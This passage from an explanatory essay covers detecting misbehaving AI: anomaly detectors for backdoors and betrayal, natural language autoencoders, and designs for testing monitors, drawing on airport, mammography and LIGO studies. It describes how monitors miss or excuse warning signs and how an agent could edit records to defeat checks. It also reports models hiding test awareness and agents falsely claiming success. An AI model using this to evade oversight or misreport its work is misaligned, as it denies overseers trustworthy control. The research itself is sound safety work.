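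The questions most relevant to the vault are those where both ways of answering give the same answer. On these, a detector based on activations scored 0.84 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 where the answers differed. Detection therefore didn't depend on the model giving an unusual answer. It may still have depended on the model recognizing a Bob-like name, which is a simpler signal than a change in how the model reached its answer.

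Attribution detectors sometimes caught differences that activation detectors missed. On Mistral's inference questions, one attribution detector scored 0.96 when Johnston and colleagues combined its results across layers, while the matching activation detector scored 0.51. But across all tasks, attribution detectors did about as well as activation detectors on Mistral and somewhat worse on Llama. Combining the two in a simple way didn't help.

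The best of these detectors averaged about 0.85 on Mistral when trained only on trusted cases. In the bell-curve model used earlier for code reviewers, that is a separation of about 1.5, enough to catch half of the anomalies while flagging 7% of normal cases. If one case in 100 were anomalous, there would be about 14 false alarms for each anomaly caught, above the limit of nine in the odd-command example. Letting the detectors also see the unlabeled test cases raised the average to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but a monitor that has to catch the first betrayal can't wait to collect them. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

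### Finding trusted cases that explain an output

A newer method looks for a shared mechanism without describing it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they measure how well the model still handles a set of trusted cases and how strongly it still favors its original answer to the new case. If the same mechanism produces both, the two measures should rise and fall together:

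score = average correlation between the new case and each trusted case

A low score means the trusted cases don't explain the answer. For example, a model may label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane, or because an attacker trained the model to give that answer whenever a small checkerboard appears. Changes to the weights that affect how the model recognizes real airplanes will have less effect on its response to the checkerboard.

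Keenan and colleagues tested the method on such backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of defense, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including in models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine activations. In the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 could catch half of the anomalies with about one false alarm for every three catches, again assuming that one case in 100 is anomalous.

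These results are much better than those for Alice and Bob, but the tasks and models were different. A backdoor may also be easier to detect than a betrayal. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to rely on weight changes that barely affect normal behavior, because otherwise the model would perform worse on ordinary tasks and someone would notice. An AI that used the same planning ability to help and to deceive its users would not need a separate mechanism, so its betrayal might correlate well with the trusted cases.

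The method also had some ability to detect unfamiliar kinds of images that contained no trigger. That could be useful, but it suggests that harmless unfamiliar images can lower the score just as a backdoor does. When Keenan and colleagues compared the images with one another, the unfamiliar and backdoored ones formed separate clusters, which might help a reviewer sort the alarms.

### From complete explanations to readable ones

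The original proposal requires a way to divide a network into mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the usual tools identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms are. For instance, a feature might correspond to "diamond" without showing how the network came to predict one. The paper adds that a detector might not need to describe what each mechanism does, as long as it could identify when an unusual one was active.

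Two leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

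The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarizes work by the company Goodfire suggesting that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one of Goodfire's tests, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This makes the network simpler to study, but researchers would still need much more to test whether a prediction has its usual cause.

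Anthropic changed direction partly because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this continues, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss more.

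A natural language autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

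Nobody can check such a description directly against what the model was thinking. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. A description could therefore contain a false statement that the second copy ignores, without making the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they used other methods to confirm what they found in Claude. The descriptions did become more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

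In the vault, a description such as "the lens is covered, so the picture will still show a diamond" would expose the tampering without anyone having to define a normal reason. It also wouldn't flag the chess game just because it was new. But a person or another model would still have to decide whether the description is alarming, and could excuse it, perhaps by assuming that the guards had covered the lens for maintenance. Mechanistic anomaly detection would avoid that step by raising the alarm on any unfamiliar reason, but it would also raise more false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

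## How to test and train a monitor to keep the alarm

Even without better ways to read a model's internal activity, engineers can make monitors less likely to explain warnings away. Some of the proposals here come from experiments on AI monitors, and others from airports, hospitals and a physics observatory, where people have long searched for rare signals.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Show the same evidence with different background information | Tested on AI monitors |
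| Record what the monitor noticed, how it explained it and how it scored it | Partly tested on AI monitors |
| Include cases where the innocent explanation is true | Tested on AI monitors |
| Plant known signals in live work | Tested elsewhere |
| Report surprise separately from the verdict | Tested elsewhere |
| Make an innocent explanation predict something checkable | Partly tested on AI monitors |
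| Judge before seeing reassuring context | Tested on AI monitors |
| Keep a running total of dismissed signs | Untested, though engineers use similar totals for sensor drift |

### Same evidence, different background

Any monitor can be tested the way the certificate experiment tested the physics monitors. An engineer takes a set of bad records and a set of harmless ones, varies only the background information, and measures how the flag rate changes in each set. The background could be anything the monitor normally sees, such as the agent's past record or its own account of the task.

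Adding background notes should change the flag rate somewhat, because some background is informative. The test therefore needs notes of known reliability. If a scanner's "safe" verdict is right only half the time, a monitor that stops flagging whenever that verdict appears gives it too much weight. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests for the opposite fault, LLM judges that keep a verdict when the context should change it, and checks whether they are more rigid on familiar topics.

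A monitor's earlier verdicts can also shift its later ones. Companies often run many items through one conversation because it is cheaper. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, comments and meals, with each item shown either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the models' answers by about five percentage points on average, and by about twice as much on items they were unsure of. Temkit says the shift is toward the earlier answers, but the average score is negative, which by the paper's own definition means a shift away from them. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, which avoids the problem in either case.

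Test records also need to be as long as real ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

### Making suspicion earn nothing

Many of the harmless test records should contain the same odd signs as the bad ones. In some, for example, a start-up script really did open the password file. Otherwise, a monitor could score well by treating every odd sign as proof of misconduct. The harmless counterparts in AutoMonitor-Bench serve a similar purpose.

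*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy, the score that Yeadon and colleagues used. It gives a monitor that flags everything no more credit than one that flags nothing. Both monitors also get zero if the score is the share of bad records caught minus the false alarm rate.

The monitor should also fill in three fields for each record: the observations it found odd, its best innocent explanation for each, and its score. If it misses a bad record, these fields help show why. An empty first field suggests that the monitor never detected the warning sign or that its world model absorbed it. A sign listed with an innocent explanation was excused, and one listed as a logging error was discarded. If the monitor called the sign bad but still gave the record a low score, it under-scored the record.

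Having to fill in the fields may change a monitor's verdict, just as having to quote evidence made monitors raise more false alarms about safety violations. An engineer should therefore run the monitor on the same records with and without the fields.

### Why people miss rare targets

In many tests half the records are bad, but in live work almost none are. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, subjects missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

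Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but if anything the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

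Detection can be much worse for even rarer targets. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to recognize one was not reliably different. In the bell-curve model, rarity raised the threshold but did not reliably change the separation between the curves. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the effect.

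The mammogram results fit this only partly. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Combined with their miss rates, these give separations of about 1.8 and 1.4. The radiologists may have been both worse at recognizing cancer in the clinic and more reluctant to report it, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

An AI monitor that judges each record in a fresh conversation cannot learn from its workload that bad records are rare, so it may not share this weakness. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) attribute most of the effect to mind wandering, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model. But people usually review the alarms that AI monitors raise, and those reviewers do have the weakness.

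### Planted targets at airports

Many airports test screeners during live work with software that inserts an X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener afterward that it was a test. Many countries require this system, called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

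Planting known threats lets supervisors measure a monitor's miss rate, which they can't do from live work because nobody knows how many real threats got through. If a company planted 100 bad records and its monitor missed 20, the true miss rate for records of that kind would probably be between 13% and 29%.

Planted targets may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters, with 50 planted targets among the real trials. In one of four experiments, this raised detection of the real targets from 69% to 74%, with no significant change in false alarms. But when students were looking for two letters and the researchers planted only one, detection of the other did not improve.

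Eye tracking showed that the share of targets students missed without ever looking at them fell from 18% to 12.5%. The share they looked straight at and still rejected did not change significantly. If AI monitors respond in the same way, planted signals would help more with signs they fail to notice than with signs they notice but explain away.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with simulated mammograms. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read it and spend the time saved on images with planted targets. With planting, people caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. In the letter searches, false alarms were too rare for Becker and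 colleagues to calculate how well people made that distinction, so their gain may also have come partly from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

Planted targets must look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A screener who learned to spot such flaws would score well but could still miss real guns. An AI monitor might likewise learn to recognize invented misconduct by its flaws. To check, an engineer could plant harmless records made by the same method. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably reacting to how they were made.

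### LIGO's secret signals

LIGO, a pair of US observatories that detect gravitational waves, used to test its analysts by having a small team secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a signal. The analysts knew this might happen, but not when or how often.

One such signal reached the Louisiana site in 2007, during shaking from earthquakes near Sumatra. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) explains that a rule for excluding noisy periods removed it from the main list of candidates. The signal did stand out in a separate check the analysts had planned for the excluded periods, but by then the organizers had revealed its details.

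A follow-up found that the earthquake was a poor explanation for the planted signal. The false matches from the earthquake involved two detectors, whereas the planted signal appeared in three and looked different. The analysts concluded that they would probably have rejected the earthquake explanation, but they already knew the signal was planted when they wrote this, so the test did not show whether they would have.

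The analysts fully investigated another signal, from September 2010, as a possible discovery before learning that it was planted. They nicknamed it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from Canis Major. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls the time and effort this took extreme, and traces some of the puzzles in their results to outdated software the organizers had used to create the signal. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, report that the upgraded LIGO planted no secret signals in its first observing run and had no plans for more. It continued to inject signals openly, which tests the instruments and software but not whether people would dismiss an unexpected signal.

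Companies that plant misconduct in live records would also have to keep reviewers from suspending an innocent user or otherwise acting on it. Evans and colleagues handled the same problem by waiting until a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, then revealing that the case was planted.

### Separating surprise from its explanation

LIGO's analysts calculated how surprising the Big Dog event was separately from deciding what had caused it. They shifted one site's data in time so that a real wave could no longer match at both sites and any remaining matches were accidental. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports five accidental matches at least as strong as the event in the equivalent of 200,000 years of data, or one every 40,000 years. Because the search had six ways to find such an event, the rate rose to about one every 7,000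 years.

All five matches paired the event's trace at one site with noise at the other. When the analysts left out the seconds around the event, no accidental match was as strong. Including the event in its own baseline had made it look less surprising. Similarly, a thief's nightly copying looks ordinary to a detector trained on those nights.

An AI company could pair an agent's commands with network traffic from another day and count how often an odd command and a large upload coincide by chance. The monitor would report that figure even when it had an innocent explanation for seeing the two together, so a reviewer could tell when the monitor had excused something very unusual.

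The analysts also tested innocent explanations. If an earthquake, a storm or a radio burst had caused the event, the sites' seismometers, microphones and radio receivers should have registered the disturbance, but they had recorded nothing that could account for the event. A known kind of glitch had occurred at one site nine seconds before the signal, but the signal lasted less than four seconds and the two did not overlap.

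This works because those instruments hardly respond to gravitational waves. Biwer and colleagues describe using openly injected signals to check for any that do. In the odd-command example, the false story about start-up scripts left the probability of misconduct at 9%. Suppose the script appears in the list of scheduled jobs in 95% of innocent cases and 5% of cases of misconduct. Finding it cuts the probability of misconduct to about 0.5%, and not finding it raises the probability to about 66%. But if a misbehaving agent can edit the list, the script may appear in 95% of misconduct cases too, in which case finding it leaves the probability at 9%.

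In the closest test of this on AI monitors, Liu and Gao used a separate check of each claim about the code, and it clearly helped one of two reviewers.

The order in which a monitor sees information also matters. It can judge an agent's commands before reading the agent's account of them, just as the physics monitors judged each solution before seeing the answer. It can then keep that first verdict on file.

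### A running total of dismissed signs

Suppose the prior for misconduct is 1% and a monitor sees a sign that is twice as likely under misconduct as under innocent work. The probability rises to only 2%, so excusing the sign is reasonable. But if ten independent signs like this turn up, the odds double ten times:

(1 / 99) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 / 99 ≈ 10.3

Odds of 10.3 to 1 are a probability of 91%. A monitor that dismisses each sign and returns to its prior still estimates the probability at 1% after the tenth. A monitor that combined the evidence from all the signs would have raised the alarm at the fourth, given an alarm threshold of 10%.

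The calculation fails if the signs share a cause. If all ten always appear together, they count as one sign, and the probability of misconduct is 2%. It can be even lower if the shared cause is as common in innocent sessions as in bad ones. Suppose each sign appears in 40% of bad sessions and 20% of innocent ones, but a maintenance script that runs in 1% of both kinds of session also produces all ten at once. Without the script, all ten would appear together in about one bad session in 10,000 and one innocent session in 10 million. So the script ran in nearly every session with all ten signs, and the probability of misconduct stays at about 1%.

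A monitor that keeps a total of warning signs should record the explanation for each sign and count signs with the same confirmed cause only once. Ten signs that one script explains are much less worrying than ten that each need a different explanation.

The total also has to go down when expected signs are absent. With the same figures, each absence multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A session with 50 independent chances for a sign and only ten signs has a combined likelihood ratio of

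2¹⁰ × 0.75⁴⁰ ≈ 0.01

so the session as a whole is strong evidence of innocence. A total that could only rise would eventually flag every long session.

A separate program should probably do the adding. In Temkit's experiment, 50 earlier verdicts shifted a model's answers no more than five did, so a model's overall impression of a long history may be a poor substitute for a sum.

### What the alarms cost

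Suppose a company monitors a million records, ten of them bad, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor raises 8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, or 1,250 false alarms per catch. Its balanced accuracy is 0.895, which looks excellent. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company spends about 104 hours on each catch. That may be worthwhile to stop a serious theft, but 1,250 false alarms per catch is far above the limit of nine in the odd-command example. To meet that limit and still catch eight bad records, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.007%.

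Published figures can hide this problem when bad records are common in the test set. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors of AI agents, and the best one caught 95.4% of bad sessions with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alarms were correct because 8.1% of the sessions were bad, a share the paper calls realistic. If only ten sessions in a million were bad, the same monitor would raise about 5,900 false alarms for each bad session it caught.

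False alarms also distort estimates of how common misconduct is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains this problem for social media posts that break the rules. The monitor flags 1.0008% of the million records, about a thousand times the true share of 0.001%. The company can correct for a known false alarm rate, but an error of 0.01 percentage points in that rate would be ten times the share it is trying to measure.

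People also take alarms less seriously when most are false, an effect called alarm fatigue. Only one alarm in 1,250 would be real here, so real alarms would be rarer than the rarest group of items in the illegal-items game. Players recognized only 27% of those items. If reviewers recognized real alarms at the same rate, they would confirm about two of the eight real alarms.

Planting bad records could help. If the company added about 1,400 and the monitor caught 80% of them, one alarm in ten would contain something to find, and reviewers would have about 11% more work. Reviewers should probably learn the answer only for the planted cases. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, perhaps because people were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find.

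### A second stage of review

A second monitor can screen the alarms before people see them. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people get about 7 true alarms and 100 false ones, or about 14 false alarms for each true one, and the overall miss rate rises from 20% to 28%. But the second monitor may keep more than 1% of the false alarms, because they come from harmless records that already looked suspicious to the first monitor. If it kept 20%, people would still get 2,000 false alarms. The second monitor's errors would probably be more independent of the first's if it saw the evidence without the first monitor's conclusion.

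The stages don't all have to be language models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares language model judges with a simple detector that scores a session from the words in it, to see how well each catches agents that report success on tasks they have failed. People who reviewed the 10% of sessions that the detector ranked most suspicious found 72% of the false successes, although half the flagged sessions were false alarms. The best language model judge's top 10% contained only 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% expected from a random selection. The judges also gave more credit to sessions in which the agent sounded confident.

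### Training that doesn't just teach suspicious words

A detector that scores words may work well until agents phrase things differently, and a language model trained as a monitor carries a similar risk. Suppose alarming words such as "bypass" or "secretly" appear in 90% of the bad records in a training set and 10% of the harmless ones. A monitor that looked only for those words would have a balanced accuracy of 0.9 without learning to recognize misconduct.

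To prevent this, designers can write each kind of record in both styles:

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | "Secretly copying the password file" | "Backing up settings", followed by an upload to an unknown server |
| Harmless | "Attacking the login page" in a test that the company ordered | "Backing up settings", followed by an upload to the company's own server |

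If all four groups are the same size, a monitor that looks only for alarming words scores 0.5. To score higher, it has to check who ordered the test and where the files went.

Designers should also exclude whole types of misconduct from training and test the monitor on those, because training can make a monitor worse at catching types it wasn't trained on, as happened with specification gaming.

Training a monitor to look for evidence against its own explanations might carry over better. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models this way on number puzzles, and the training partly carried over to other tasks, but nobody has shown that it helps a model monitor agents. An engineer could test this by giving the trained monitor access to the list of scheduled jobs and counting how often it checks the list before excusing the unusual command.
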